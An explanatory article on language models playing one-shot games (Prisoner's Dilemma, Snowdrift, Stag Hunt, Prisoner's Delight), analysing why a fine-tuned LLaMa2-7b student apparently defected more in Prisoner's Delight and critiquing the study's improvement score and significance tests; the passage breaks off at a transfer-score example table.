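# Why fine-tuned language models may defect more in cooperative games, and how framing changes their choices

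## The four games and what defection means in each

Researchers often study how language models treat other agents by having them play two-player games from game theory. Each player chooses to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice, and a table sets how many points each player gets for every combination of choices. Economists, biologists and psychologists have used these games for decades, so researchers can compare a model's choices with a large body of theory and human results.

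In *Large Model Strategic Thinking, Small Model Efficiency*, Lore, Ilami and Heydari (2024) trained a small model to imitate the play of a larger, more capable one, hoping to make the small model a better strategist. In some versions of the Prisoner's Delight, however, it defected more often after training than before. This is hard to explain, because defecting in the Prisoner's Delight loses a player points whatever the other player does, so neither a player who wants points nor one who wants to be nice has a reason to do it.

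A fine-tuned model may defect more because training changed its goals, because it misreads the payoffs, or because its answers drifted for reasons unrelated to the game. Choosing between these explanations requires calculating how much a defection lowers payoffs, and whose, in each of the games these studies use.

### The payoffs

Each player either cooperates (C) or defects (D). If both cooperate, each gets R points, the reward. If both defect, each gets P, the punishment. If they choose differently, the defector gets T, the temptation, and the cooperator gets S, the sucker's payoff. The ranking of these four payoffs determines which game they are playing.

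Lorè and Heydari (2023), in *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models*, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMa-2 on four such games. They used the same four numbers every time (10, 5, 3 and 2) and only moved them around:

| Game | Ranking | Both C (R) | C against D (S) | D against C (T) | Both D (P) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | T > R > P > S | 5 | 2 | 10 | 3 |
| Snowdrift | T > R > S > P | 5 | 3 | 10 | 2 |
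| Stag Hunt | R > T > P > S | 10 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Prisoner's Delight | R > T > S > P | 10 | 3 | 5 | 2 |

Snowdrift is also known as Chicken, and the Prisoner's Delight as Harmony. Swapping S and P turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into Snowdrift, swapping R and T turns it into the Stag Hunt, and making both swaps turns it into the Prisoner's Delight.

Each ranking fits a familiar situation. *Cooperating to show that you care* illustrates the Dilemma with a mother who trusts her campmates to mind her child. The campmates would rather sleep, and if they do, she is worse off than if she had never relied on them. *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas on Complex Networks* illustrates the Snowdrift game with two men in a car on a blocked road. Each would like the other to shovel, but would shovel alone rather than stay stuck. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag only together, and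 a hunter who doubts his partner does better to go after smaller game.

The Delight has no equally famous story, but suppose two neighbours can each clear a ditch, and each cleared ditch benefits each of them by more than the effort of digging it. Each is then better off digging, whatever the other does. A neighbour who stays indoors while the other digs does slightly better than the digger, because he gets the same benefit without the work, but he would have been better off still if he had dug too.

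The idler has that small advantage in all four games. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* lists it as one of three properties they share: mutual cooperation beats mutual defection (R > P), a defector out-earns a cooperator when they meet (T > S), and everyone prefers a cooperative partner (R > S and T > P). A social dilemma in the ordinary sense also needs a possible conflict between what is best for one player and what is best for both. The Delight has no such conflict, and Lorè and Heydari call it an anti-dilemma.

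### The gain from cooperating

Let q be the chance that the other player cooperates. A player who cooperates expects qR + (1 − q)S points, and a player who defects expects qT + (1 − q)P. Subtracting the second amount from the first gives the gain from cooperating:

q(R − T) + (1 − q)(S − P)

So everything depends on two differences, R − T against a cooperator and S − P against a defector. *Cooperation, Norms, and Revolutions* classifies symmetric two-by-two games by exactly this pair. With Lorè and Heydari's numbers the pair takes only four values:

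| Game | R − T | S − P | Gain from cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | −5 | −1 | −1 − 4q |
| Snowdrift | −5 | +1 | 1 − 6q |
| Stag Hunt | +5 | −1 | 6q − 1 |
| Prisoner's Delight | +5 | +1 | 1 + 4q |

In the Dilemma, the gain from cooperating is negative for every q. Cooperating earns one point less than defecting if the other player is certain to defect, and five points less if the other player is certain to cooperate. Defecting is therefore the dominant action, meaning it earns more whatever the other player does. In the Delight, cooperating is dominant and earns between one and five points more than defecting. Lorè and Heydari call a dominant action the only "justifiable" one.

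Snowdrift and the Stag Hunt have no dominant action. The better choice depends on q, the probability that the other player cooperates, and changes at q = 1/6. A player should cooperate in the Stag Hunt if it thinks q is above 1/6, and in Snowdrift only if it thinks q is below 1/6.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing strategy alone. Chan, Riché and Clifton (2023), in *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models*, point out that the Dilemma has only one, in which both players defect even though both would prefer mutual cooperation. The Delight also has only one, in which both cooperate. The Stag Hunt has an equilibrium at mutual cooperation and another at mutual defection, while Snowdrift has equilibria in which one player cooperates and the other defects. The Stag Hunt and Snowdrift also each have an equilibrium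 in which both players choose at random, cooperating with probability 1/6.

Lorè and Heydari use this randomised equilibrium as their benchmark for Snowdrift and the Stag Hunt. It is a weak benchmark for the Stag Hunt, because two players who follow it earn about 3.3 points each on average, while both cooperating is also an equilibrium and would earn them 10 each. The formulas also cast some doubt on the study's criticism of GPT-4. GPT-4 tended to defect in the Dilemma and Snowdrift and to cooperate in the Stag Hunt and the Delight, which Lorè and Heydari read as a coarse sorting of four games into two groups. But a player who wants points, and who thinks the other player's chance of cooperating is above one in six, should make the same choices.

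The Dilemma and the Delight avoid this problem because the best action in each doesn't depend on what the other player does. They are also exact mirrors, since −1 − 4q is the negative of 1 + 4q. In both games one action earns a player 10 or 3 points and the other earns 5 or 2, and only the letters on the actions are swapped. A player who cares only about its own points, slips occasionally, and expects the same of its partner in both games should slip equally often in each. Its defection rate in the Delight should therefore match its cooperation rate in the Dilemma. If a model's two rates differ, something besides its own points must be affecting its answers. This might be a preference for one letter, the story around the game, the memory of a famous puzzle, or the other player's points.

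### Self-interest and rivalry

The other player's points do not swap places so neatly, and this makes the Delight a useful test. Imagine a player who wants to finish ahead of its partner and does not care how many points it collects on the way. Its score is its own points minus the other's. If both players choose the same action, that margin is zero. A lone defector leads by T − S, and a lone cooperator trails by T − S. Cooperating therefore worsens the margin by T − S whatever the other player does:

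| Game | Own points gained by cooperating | Change in margin over the other player |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | −1 − 4q | −8 |
| Snowdrift | 1 − 6q | −7 |
| Stag Hunt | 6q − 1 | −3 |
| Prisoner's Delight | 1 + 4q | −2 |

Since T is larger than S in all four games, the rival defects in all four. A self-interested player defects in the Dilemma and cooperates in the Delight. Because both defect in the Dilemma, an observer can't tell them apart from that game alone. In the Delight they choose differently, whatever either expects its partner to do.

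People sometimes act like the rival. Poncela-Casasnovas, Gutiérrez-Roig and colleagues (2016), in *Humans display a reduced set of consistent behavioral phenotypes in dyadic games*, had volunteers play games of this kind and grouped them by how they played. Roughly a third fell into the largest group, labelled "Envious", according to Medical Xpress' *Study suggests a large percentage of people facing a social conflict* (2016). Members of that group tended not to cooperate even when this reduced their own reward. A language model learns from text that people wrote, so it could have picked up at least the outlines of rivalry as a motive.

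The rivalry has to be fairly strong, though. Defecting in the Delight lowers a player's own score by 1 + 4q points and its partner's by 3 + 4q. This is worthwhile only if the player values each point its partner loses at more than (1 + 4q)/(3 + 4q) of a point of its own. That threshold is one third if the partner is certain to defect and five sevenths if the partner is certain to cooperate, so a player with a weak wish to win defects only if it also expects its partner to defect.

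Concern for the other player, or for the pair, gives no reason to defect in the Delight either. Mutual cooperation there yields 20 points in total, compared with 8 when one player defects and 4 when both do. In this version of the Dilemma, however, defection is not always selfish. Two cooperators earn 10 points in total, while a defector and a cooperator earn 12, so a player who wanted the largest total would defect against a known cooperator. Two players who met repeatedly would each earn more by taking turns as the defector (six points a round on average) than by cooperating every time (five).

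Defection in the Delight does not prove that a model is a rival, since it may have miscalculated. In *Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure*, the journal version of their study, Lorè and Heydari (2024) attribute such defection to a lapse in rationality at best and spitefulness at worst. When they asked GPT-3.5 to explain a defection in the Delight, it listed the payoffs correctly but then treated 2 as larger than 3. Ordinary self-interest cannot explain defection in this game, but further tests are needed to distinguish rivalry from error.

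### How a language model plays

A language model plays a game by completing a text. In Lorè and Heydari's set-up, one instruction gave the model a role and described an occasion, and a second message listed the four outcomes in points. The actions were labelled only "C" and "D". The second message told the model to aim for the highest possible score given the other player's action, so a model that defected in Prisoner's Delight to stay ahead of the other player would also have been going against its instructions.

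The same message included instructions to think carefully step by step but to answer with exactly one letter. Lorè and Heydari capped replies at 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) for the OpenAI models and at 8 for LLaMa-2, so the models had almost no room to work out the comparison in writing. Their choices are closer to first reactions than to calculations, and a model that reasons at length before it answers might well choose differently on the same prompt.

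The answer itself involves chance. At each step a model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likelier tokens. The software raises each probability to the power of one over the temperature, then rescales the results. Lorè and Heydari set the temperature to 0.8, as did Lore and colleagues, who describe this as high. Even at 0.8, the software draws likelier tokens slightly more often than the model's own probabilities would imply. If a model gives C a probability of 70% and D 30%, the software draws C about 74% of the time.

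Because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, both teams ran every prompt 300 times, with no memory of earlier runs. The share of runs in which the model picks C is its cooperation rate for that prompt. With 300 runs, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of nearly six percentage points either way, and two such rates must differ by about eight points to be statistically different by the usual test. This margin accounts only for random variation between runs, not for how the rate would change if someone reworded the prompt.

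A cooperation rate between 0 and 100% also means different things in different games. In Snowdrift or the Stag Hunt, it might reflect a sensible mixture of two defensible actions. In the Delight, defecting always loses points, so a rate of 80% means the model lost points unnecessarily in a fifth of its runs. A model that answers at random cooperates 50% of the time in every game. Training that only made answers noisier would therefore look like growing hostility in the Delight, where the right rate is 100%, and like growing kindness in the Dilemma, where a self-interested player never cooperates.

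These games were one-shot, so the players met only once and had no reputation at stake. Other studies use repeated games, in which each player sees what the other did in earlier rounds. In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025), models played a fixed number of rounds against each other, against simple strategies and against people. Repetition changes what defection means, because a player may defect to punish an earlier defection, or cooperate now in the hope of cooperation later. It can also make behaviour in the four games more similar. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games*, which uses computer simulations of repeated play with evolving strategies, reports a final cooperation rate of about 80% in the Dilemma and 89% in the Delight, even though the two games have opposite one-shot equilibria. One-shot play is therefore a clearer test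 of whether a model prefers to beat its partner.

### Five social settings

The role and the occasion around a game form its framing: story, wording and display, everything that can change while the payoffs stay fixed. Game theory predicts that framing makes no difference as long as the incentives are the same. Lorè and Heydari therefore placed each of the four games in five social settings, for 20 combinations in all, and Lore and colleagues reused the five settings for their training data:

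- A summit of heads of state. The model acts for one of two nations on neutral terms, and points stand for economic gains or geopolitical advantage.
- A meeting of chief executives from two firms, also on neutral terms. Points stand for profit.
- A joint commitment on environmental regulation by two industry leaders whose choices smaller firms tend to copy. Points combine the company's interests with its public image.
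- A talk between team-mates who barely know each other and are competing for promotion. Points stand for promotion opportunities.
- A chat between friends who must each choose a code of conduct. Points are a subjective score for what is good for the friendship and fits the player's own values.

In every setting, the players meet once, cannot communicate beforehand and choose between "C" and "D". But the settings affect how often models cooperate, most visibly the one with friends. The overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still draws on Lorè and Heydari's distinction between working out the best action from a game's structure and responding to the story around it.

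However, each story also changes why points are worth having. The friends' points already include the good of the friendship, so a model that cooperates with a friend in the Dilemma may be acting on what the story says. The team-mates story raises the opposite problem. If only one of two colleagues can get a promotion, the goal is to finish ahead, so a reader who assumes this has a reason to defect even in the Delight. The prompt does not say that only one of them can succeed, but the motive that the Delight is supposed to expose could still come from the story rather than from a lasting trait of the model.

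When a game is told as a story with no numbers, it can also be hard to tell which game it is. Chan and colleagues had crowdworkers and a language model write such scenarios and judge whether they fitted the intended game. The judges did badly, with false positive rates as high as 0.85 for the Dilemma. Stating the payoffs in points at least lets anyone check which game the model was playing.

### What fine-tuning changes

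A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that turn a prompt into probabilities for the next token. Fine-tuning adjusts those weights by training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples or rewards. Most of the chat models in these experiments had already had some fine-tuning, because developers use it to make models helpful and polite before release.

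In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies both the prompts and the answers. Training adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of each token in those answers. The points scored in the game don't affect this process, so if the supplied answers choose D in 30% of cases, a model that learns to match them perfectly will also choose D in 30% of cases, whether or not D was a good move. If each answer consists of one letter and a paragraph of explanation, most of the tokens the model is trained on come from the explanation.

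In reinforcement learning, the model produces a reply, a rule scores it, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The rule therefore determines what the model learns to pursue. A rule that rewards a player's own points should push a model towards D in the Dilemma and C in the Delight, while one that rewards the margin over the other player should push it towards D in both.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes a model's original weights and trains a small correction to them. Developers can use it with supervised examples or with rewards. For a table of weights with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, full training would adjust almost 17 million numbers. LoRA can instead train two thin tables, one of 4,096 by 8 and the other of 8 by 4,096, and add their product to the original. Together they contain about 65,000 numbers, or 0.4% of the full count. This reduction lets a university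 group train a model of several billion weights at modest cost, but the correction still applies to every prompt the model receives afterwards, including prompts about games that were not in the training set.

Lore and colleagues fine-tuned their small model on supervised examples using LoRA, so training never gave it points for its choices or rewarded it for beating another player. If it did come to defect more in the Delight, the cause must be the answers it copied or its errors in copying them.

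## A small model trained to imitate a larger one

Lore and colleagues wanted a cheap model that would play games the way an expensive one does. Researchers use language models to stand in for people in simulations, but a simulation with many agents runs its model so often that a large one becomes too expensive. The small model they tested was far cheaper, but its choices barely changed with the game or the story around it. They hoped that training it on a larger model's answers would make its choices depend on both.

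Lore and colleagues describe this skill as part of theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, intentions and desires to others. They used LLaMa2-70b, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, as the teacher and LLaMa2-7b, which has a tenth as many, as the student. Both were behind the state of the art by 2024, but the researchers found that LLaMa-2 models played the least erratically and were much easier to fine-tune.

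*Agentic Large Language Models* reviews benchmark studies and concludes that neither size nor the standard aids to reasoning reliably improve social strategic behaviour. Lore and colleagues had a more specific reason to trust LLaMa-2 as the teacher, because it had adjusted its choices to both the game and the setting in the 2023 study. Still, when they report that the student improved, they mean that its choices became more like the teacher's, whether or not the teacher's choices were good moves.

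### Training and testing

The teacher answered each of the 20 scenarios (four games in five social settings) 300 times, producing 6,000 answers, each with a choice and an explanation. Lore and colleagues paired the answers with their prompts and used LoRA to fine-tune the student on the pairs. They concede that the explanations might include imprecise reasoning and probably do not reflect how the teacher really reached its choices. They kept the explanations because they expected them to contain useful guidance about strategy and social cues.

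Lore and colleagues trained the student on choices with explanations but asked for its choice alone when they tested it. The comparison with the teacher has the same mismatch, because the teacher had to explain the choices used in that comparison. They also ran the teacher without explanations to check whether its preferences were stable, but they describe this in the notes to their code as an extra test that they left out of the paper's results.

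Lore and colleagues first retested the student on the 20 scenarios it had trained on. They then tried 12 new scenarios, which placed the same four games in three unfamiliar settings labelled "sports", "ventcap" and "roomsharing". Another 20 scenarios kept the original settings but doubled every payoff. The last test was a public goods game, in which each member of a group decides how much to donate to a shared pool. Donations help the group, but each donor would do better by keeping the money, so the researchers treat the game as a Prisoner's Dilemma with many players.

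Before training, the student clearly preferred to cooperate but otherwise seemed to act almost at random. It cooperated less with friends than in nearly all the other settings, the reverse of what the stories suggest. Among the five versions of the Delight, it cooperated least in the one with friends, even though both the payoffs and the story favour cooperation there.

### How the score works

Lore and colleagues measure learning with a score they call improvement. For each scenario they count the runs in which each model cooperated. C70b is the teacher's count, C7b is the student's count before training and C7bFt is its count afterwards:

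improvement = 1 − (C70b − C7bFt) / (C70b − C7b)

The formula can be rearranged as (C7bFt − C7b) / (C70b − C7b), which is how far the student moved toward the teacher divided by the original gap between them. A score of 1 (or 100%) means the student now cooperates exactly as often as the teacher. Lore and colleagues describe 0 as perfect divergence, but a student scores 0 whenever training leaves its cooperation count unchanged, even if it was already close to the teacher.

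In an invented example, the student cooperates in 240 of 300 runs before training and the teacher cooperates in 210. If the student drops to 200 after training, its score is 1 − (210 − 200) / (210 − 240), or 1.33. The student moved in the right direction but went past the teacher, which Lore and colleagues call overcorrection. If the student instead rises to 250, its score is −0.33. They call this exacerbation, because training has strengthened a tendency that the teacher's answers should have weakened.

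The score becomes unstable when the teacher and student start with similar cooperation rates. At a cooperation rate of 80%, two batches of 300 runs from the same model can easily differ by ten cooperative runs. By chance alone, that difference changes the score by 0.1 if the student starts 100 cooperative runs away from the teacher, but by 5 if it starts two away. The student then appears to have moved either far past the teacher or away from it. If they start level, the score is undefined because the formula divides by zero.

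For a given amount of movement towards the teacher, the improvement measure used by Lore and colleagues gives a lower score when the student started further away. A student that moves 20 runs closer scores 1 if the two began 20 runs apart and 0.2 if they began 100 apart. Lore and colleagues describe the opposite, writing that a larger initial difference produces a higher improvement.

This problem is likely to appear in the Delight. The untrained student leaned towards cooperation everywhere, and LLaMa-2 had preferred to cooperate in the Delight in all five settings in 2023. The two models may therefore have started close together in that game, in which case a negative score would be a poor measure of how many extra defections the student made. The number of runs in which the student changed its choice would be more useful.

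### Gains on familiar and new scenarios

On the 20 training scenarios, the student improved by an average of 46%, so by this measure it closed a little under half the gap with its teacher. In the three new settings, the average was 18%. Lore and colleagues expected a drop, since models usually do worse on material they have not seen. They found no overcorrection or exacerbation in the new settings. The student improved most in the Delight and in interactions between friends, and least in the Stag Hunt.

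For an entirely new kind of game, Lore and colleagues report that training closed 28% of the gap between student and teacher, which matches the public goods results. The teacher donated 7 in all 300 runs, while the student's average donation rose from 5.49 before training to 5.92 afterwards, closing 0.43 of the 1.51 gap. The researchers report that this increase is statistically significant, and a recalculation from their means and standard deviations agrees, since the increase is nearly six times its standard error. They acknowledge that giving more may not be better strategy. But because the game has a friendly setting, they attribute the increase to the teacher's sensitivity to context, which they believe the student acquired through fine-tuning.

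This result is evidence against the idea that fine-tuning made the student generally more hostile. The trained student donated more in the public goods game, even though donors give something up. A model that had come to dislike cooperation would probably not show it mainly in the Delight, where cooperating requires no sacrifice.

### What the versions report about the Delight

Lore and colleagues posted four versions of the paper between 5 August and 30 October 2024, and they discuss the Delight only briefly. In the first version, they report that the extra defection occurred in the team-mates setting and suggest that the student treated that setting as hostile. In the conclusion of the last version, they list the increase in defection among the study's limitations.

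The wording of the conclusion also varies. In one version, Lore and colleagues write that in Prisoner's Delight "some contexts were associated with an increased rate of defection post-fine-tuning". In another, they refer to more defection "in certain contexts, like Prisoner's Delight". Here the context is the game itself, so it is unclear whether defection rose in one social setting or several.

They attribute the result to the aim of the training, which was a model that weighs social cues as well as payoffs, and they warn that such a model won't always play to maximise points. That would be a reasonable defence of a student that cooperated with a friend in the Dilemma, but it is weaker in the Delight, where a defector gains only a lead over its partner. Social awareness could explain defecting there only if the student had taken the story to be about winning.

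The main text does not state how often the student cooperated in the Delight before training. The charts of the untrained models group answers either by game or by setting, and the chart of the trained student shows improvement scores. Readers can therefore tell that defection rose in some versions of the Delight, but not by how much.

Lore and colleagues give other examples of exacerbation and overcorrection in their more detailed account of irregular results. In the Dilemma between team-mates, an example of exacerbation, the student cooperated more after training although the teacher cooperated less. In Snowdrift between friends, an example of overcorrection, the teacher cooperated less than the untrained student, and the trained student cooperated less still. They note that these irregularities affect only some scenarios and that half of the irregularities are overcorrections. The cause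 is uncertain, but they mention high temperature and the model's limitations as possibilities.

If the versions describe the same trained student, the team-mates setting made it defect more in the Delight and cooperate more in the Dilemma. Both changes were errors, because defecting never gives a player a higher payoff in the Delight, and cooperating never does in the Dilemma.

### Nearly the same rate in every game

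The last version includes a table of the trained student's cooperation rates, so readers can check how well the student distinguishes the games. The figures below are percentages of 300 runs, with rates under doubled payoffs in brackets. The averages in the bottom row are recalculated from the table's rounded rates.

| Setting | Dilemma | Snowdrift | Stag Hunt | Delight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads of state | 74 (71) | 71 (74) | 72 (69) | 75 (70) |
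| Chief executives | 74 (70) | 74 (76) | 71 (63) | 74 (76) |
| Environmental regulation | 63 (66) | 62 (67) | 65 (64) | 69 (72) |
| Team-mates | 75 (71) | 70 (72) | 74 (71) | 74 (76) |
| Friends | 75 (70) | 76 (76) | 71 (77) | 79 (74) |
| Average | 72 (70) | 71 (73) | 71 (69) | 74 (74) |

With the original payoffs, the student cooperates in about 74% of Delight runs and 72% of Dilemma runs. According to a recalculation, chance alone could easily produce this gap, even with 1,500 runs of each game. The student therefore cooperates about equally often in the two games, even though their best actions are opposite.

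The student cooperates about three times in four whatever the payoffs are. It defects 26% of the time in the Delight and cooperates 72% of the time in the Dilemma, whereas a player who wanted points and occasionally slipped would do the two about equally often. The student doesn't look like a rival either, since a rival would defect in both games. Against a partner who plays the same way, the student loses about four points on average each time it defects in the Delight.

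The student cooperates in about 65% of runs when the story concerns environmental regulation, compared with an average of 74% in the other four settings. The sixteen rates behind that average vary no more than chance would produce. Their recalculated standard deviation is 2.3 percentage points, while batches of 300 draws with a fixed 74% chance of cooperating would have one of about 2.5. Outside the environmental setting, the table is therefore consistent with a student whose choices don't depend on the game or the story.

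Even the student's low cooperation in the environmental setting does not seem to come from its teacher. This was LLaMa-2's second most cooperative setting in the 2023 study, after the one with friends, but it is the student's least cooperative. The comparison isn't exact, because LLaMa-2 gave only its choices in 2023, while as the teacher in 2024 it also gave reasons. But if the teacher's settings ranked the same way in 2024, the student's behavior in this one is the opposite of what its training examples showed.

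The friends version of the Delight offers some evidence that the student may have begun to respond to friendship after training. It was the untrained student's least cooperative version of that game and became the most cooperative after training, at 79%. With doubled payoffs, however, the rate falls to 74%, below the rates with team-mates and chief executives.

### What doubling the payoffs can prove

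Doubling every payoff does not change the ranking of the four outcomes or the point at which a player should switch between cooperating and defecting in Snowdrift or the Stag Hunt. A player who understood the original game should therefore choose as before, and Lore and colleagues found that the student mostly did. They conclude that it can recognise games whose structure it has already seen.

Their statistical tests contain an error, though correcting it helps their case. The table reports a z-score for each scenario, which is the difference between two rates divided by its standard error, a measure of how much that difference would vary by chance. In the Dilemma between team-mates, the student's rate fell from 75% to 71%, and the reported z-score is 1.6. That comes from dividing four percentage points by 2.5, the standard error of a single rate. But each rate comes from 300 runs and varies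 by chance, so the divisor should be the standard error of their difference. Recalculated, that is 3.6 points, which gives a z-score of 1.1.

The reported p-values are also one-sided, meaning they give the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large in one particular direction. With the usual two-sided test and the corrected standard error, seven of the eight differences marked as significant are no longer significant. The exception is the Stag Hunt between chief executives, where cooperation fell from 71% to 63% (a recalculated z-score of about 2.1). Chance would produce, on average, one such result in a set of twenty comparisons even if doubling had no effect in any of them.

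So the student's choices are at least as stable as Lore and colleagues claim. But a model that ignores payoffs would also be stable when someone doubles them, and so would a coin that lands on C three times in four. The student's choices would show that it uses the payoffs only if those choices changed when the best action changes, as it does between the Dilemma and the Delight.

In the doubled games, the student shows a faint sign of telling the games apart. It cooperates in 73.6% of Delight runs and 69.6% of Dilemma runs, a gap somewhat larger than chance would usually produce (a recalculation gives a z-score of about 2.4). But it cooperates least in the Stag Hunt, at 69%, even though cooperating is the better choice there whenever the partner is likely to cooperate. A student that weighed the payoffs and expected others to play roughly as it does should have cooperated about as often in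 the Stag Hunt as in the Delight.

### Four possible causes

The explanation that best fits the table is that the student learned how often its teacher defects overall, but not when. If the student cannot tell the Dilemma from the Delight, the best it can do is defect at the teacher's average rate in both. A student that began with too strong a preference for C would therefore learn to defect more everywhere, including in the Delight.

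An invented example shows how this could produce both an impressive average and the strange cases. Suppose the student cooperates in 85% of runs in every game before training and 74% afterwards, while the teacher cooperates in 40% of Dilemma runs and 95% of Delight runs. The student has moved closer to the teacher in the Dilemma, where it scores 0.24, and further away in the Delight, where it scores −1.1. In a third game, where the teacher cooperates in 80% of runs, the student has overshot and scores 2.2. These results would be classed as learning, exacerbation and overcorrection respectively, although the student's cooperation rate fell by 11 percentage points in every game.

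This account also explains why, in the team-mates setting, one rate could end up too low and the other too high. Training that pulled every rate towards about 74% would lower the Delight rate if it had started higher and raise the Dilemma rate if it had started lower. The two rates are now 74% and 75%.

Some results fit this explanation less well. The environmental setting has its own, lower cooperation rate. In the new settings, the student's improvement in the Delight was among its largest, although a uniform drop might have moved it away from the teacher there. If the explanation is right, the teacher's overall cooperation rate should be near the student's 72%, but the main text does not report it.

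Lore and colleagues suggested that the student read the team-mates setting as hostile. This idea has some basis in the prompt, since a model that assumed only one of the two could be promoted would have a reason to try to finish ahead.

But the student's choices give this idea little support. A student that had become hostile towards team-mates should defect against them in other games too, yet Lore and colleagues report that it cooperated more with them in the Dilemma after training. Its average cooperation rate across the four games is 73%, whether it plays with team-mates, chief executives or heads of state. Its current rate in the team-mates Delight is ordinary, so if it did defect more often there than before, this may be because its earlier cooperation rate was unusually high.

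The student could also have copied the teacher's mistakes. In 2023, Lorè and Heydari asked LLaMa-2 to explain a defection in the Delight between chief executives. The model answered that if the other firm cooperated, its own firm would earn 3 points by cooperating and 5 by defecting, but cooperating would earn 10. It also said that if the other firm defected, its own firm would earn 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting, but defecting would earn only 2.

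LLaMa-2 had taken the two payoffs that apply when the players choose differently and used them for every outcome. It left out the 10 points for mutual cooperation and described 5 as the highest possible payoff. Its conclusion followed from those wrong numbers, since defecting would have been the better choice whatever the other firm did. Its answer did not mention wanting to beat the other firm. This is the clearest example in either study of a model that defects in the Delight because it has misread the game.

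If similar explanations appeared among the teacher's 6,000 answers, the student trained on them as though they were correct. An explanation that lists false payoffs and ends in D could teach it to associate the Delight's numbers with defection. But the 2023 explanation is a single example, and Lorè and Heydari note that LLaMa-2 usually cooperated in the Delight. A student that copied accurately would also make these mistakes only as often as its teacher. The mistakes could make its choices more extreme than the teacher's, or shift them in another direction, only if it applied them more widely than the teacher did. Counting how many of the teacher's explanations misstate the payoffs would show how common the problem was.

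Finally, sampling noise at the temperature of 0.8 could explain part of the increase. Near a rate of 75%, two batches of 300 runs must differ by about seven percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. If the untrained student cooperated in 80% of its Delight runs with team-mates, its drop to 74% would be within that margin. A few odd results should also be expected by chance among twenty scenarios. Lore and colleagues acknowledge that answers at high temperature are volatile and that a larger experiment would help.

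The student defected in roughly a quarter of its 1,500 runs in the Delight, with a margin of about two points either way. Noise therefore cannot explain everything, and only the size of the change is in doubt. The results also come from one trained student. A second round of training on the same answers could have produced a model that behaved somewhat differently, and more runs of this student would not remove that uncertainty.

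These causes can combine. A student that mostly learned an overall rate could also have learned some faulty explanations, and noise would determine which scenarios looked worst. None of these causes requires the student to have learned a preference for its partner losing, and its behaviour in the Dilemma and the public goods game shows no sign of one.

### Later work

No published replication of the study appears to use models from 2025 or 2026. The MAGICS Lab at Northeastern University, which produced the study, still listed it in 2026 as a preprint under review. Lorè defended his dissertation in December 2025. The Network Science Institute's announcement of the defense, *Large Language Models as Strategic Agents* (2025), described the same transfer from a 70-billion-weight model to a 7-billion-weight one as preserving the larger model's decision patterns. A paper in *Proceedings of the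 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) does not repeat the study but cites it as a promising way to improve small models, which often gain little from prompts that ask for step-by-step reasoning.

Lore and colleagues expected their main findings to apply to newer models, but this remains a guess, which matters particularly for the Delight. A student that could tell the four games apart before training would be less likely to settle on one defection rate for all of them, so the same procedure might not increase defection.

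Resolving much of the uncertainty about the original result doesn't require a new model. Lore and colleagues have posted the training answers, the fine-tuned student and the results for the original scenarios, including those of the untrained student. Counting the answers in those files would give the missing rates for Prisoner's Delight before and after fine-tuning.

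## How training on one game changes play in another

Lore and colleagues trained their student on all four games together, so their results can't show whether training on one game changed how it played another, an effect researchers call transfer. For example, a small model that learned to defect in the Dilemma might also defect in the Delight, where defecting is a mistake.

In *Strategy, Not Payoffs*, Caiata, Pulyassary and colleagues (2026) measured transfer between games using 49 open models with at most 3 billion weights each. They fine-tuned a separate copy of each model on each of 15 games, producing 735 fine-tuned models. The games included the Dilemma, the Stag Hunt, Snowdrift (which they call Chicken) and the Delight (which they call Harmony). They then tested every fine-tuned model on all 15 games and compared its play with the original model's.

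### Training towards equilibrium play

Lore and colleagues took their training answers from a larger model, whereas Caiata and colleagues calculated theirs using game theory. For each game, they generated 20,000 examples whose payoffs varied but always met the game's defining conditions. The prompts described the actions' payoffs but didn't name the game. They labeled each action with a random capital letter and listed the actions in random order, so a model could not succeed by always choosing the same letter or position.

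The answer to each example was a single letter, drawn with the probabilities in the game's Nash equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this was always the letter for defecting, and in the Prisoner's Delight always the letter for cooperating. For games with several equilibria, the letter was drawn from the one in which players choose at random. With Lorè and Heydari's payoffs, this would teach a model to defect in five out of six Stag Hunts. Such training can therefore increase defection simply because the examples give defection as the answer.

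Fine-tuning can also move a larger model towards equilibrium play. In *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs*, Huh and Mohapatra (2025) fine-tuned Gemma 3, a Google model with 12 billion weights, on five classic games. They combined questions with known answers, ratings from language models, and a method that favours equilibrium outcomes. The model's choices rarely formed an equilibrium before training and did so much more often afterwards, which meant more mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

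Snowdrift remained difficult because Huh and Mohapatra wanted one player to defect and the other to cooperate, but both players used the same weights. Two players who defect with the same probability choose differently at most half the time, so something has to determine which of them cooperates. Caiata and colleagues avoided this problem by training each model only to match one player's equilibrium probabilities. Huh and Mohapatra did not include the Delight among their five games or test whether training on one game affected play in another.

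### How the transfer score works

Caiata and colleagues compared the probabilities that a model gave to the available letters with the equilibrium probabilities. They squared the differences and averaged them to get the model's error. If the equilibrium always selects one of two actions, and the model gives that action a probability of p, the error is (1 − p)². They averaged this over 2,000 new payoff tables for each combination of model, training game and test game. The transfer score then compares the errors before and after training:

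transfer score = log((error before + c) / (error after + c))

Here c is a small number, about 0.003, that keeps the score from becoming very large when an error is close to zero. A positive score means training on one game brought the model closer to equilibrium in the other, a negative score means it moved the model further away, and a score near zero means the error barely changed.

Suppose a model gives each action a 50% chance in the Delight, so its error is 0.25. After training on some other game, it might play the Delight in any of these invented ways (the scores use natural logarithms):

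| Play in the Delight after training | Cooperation rate | Error | Transfer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives cooperation 90% every time | 90% | 0.01 | 3.0 |
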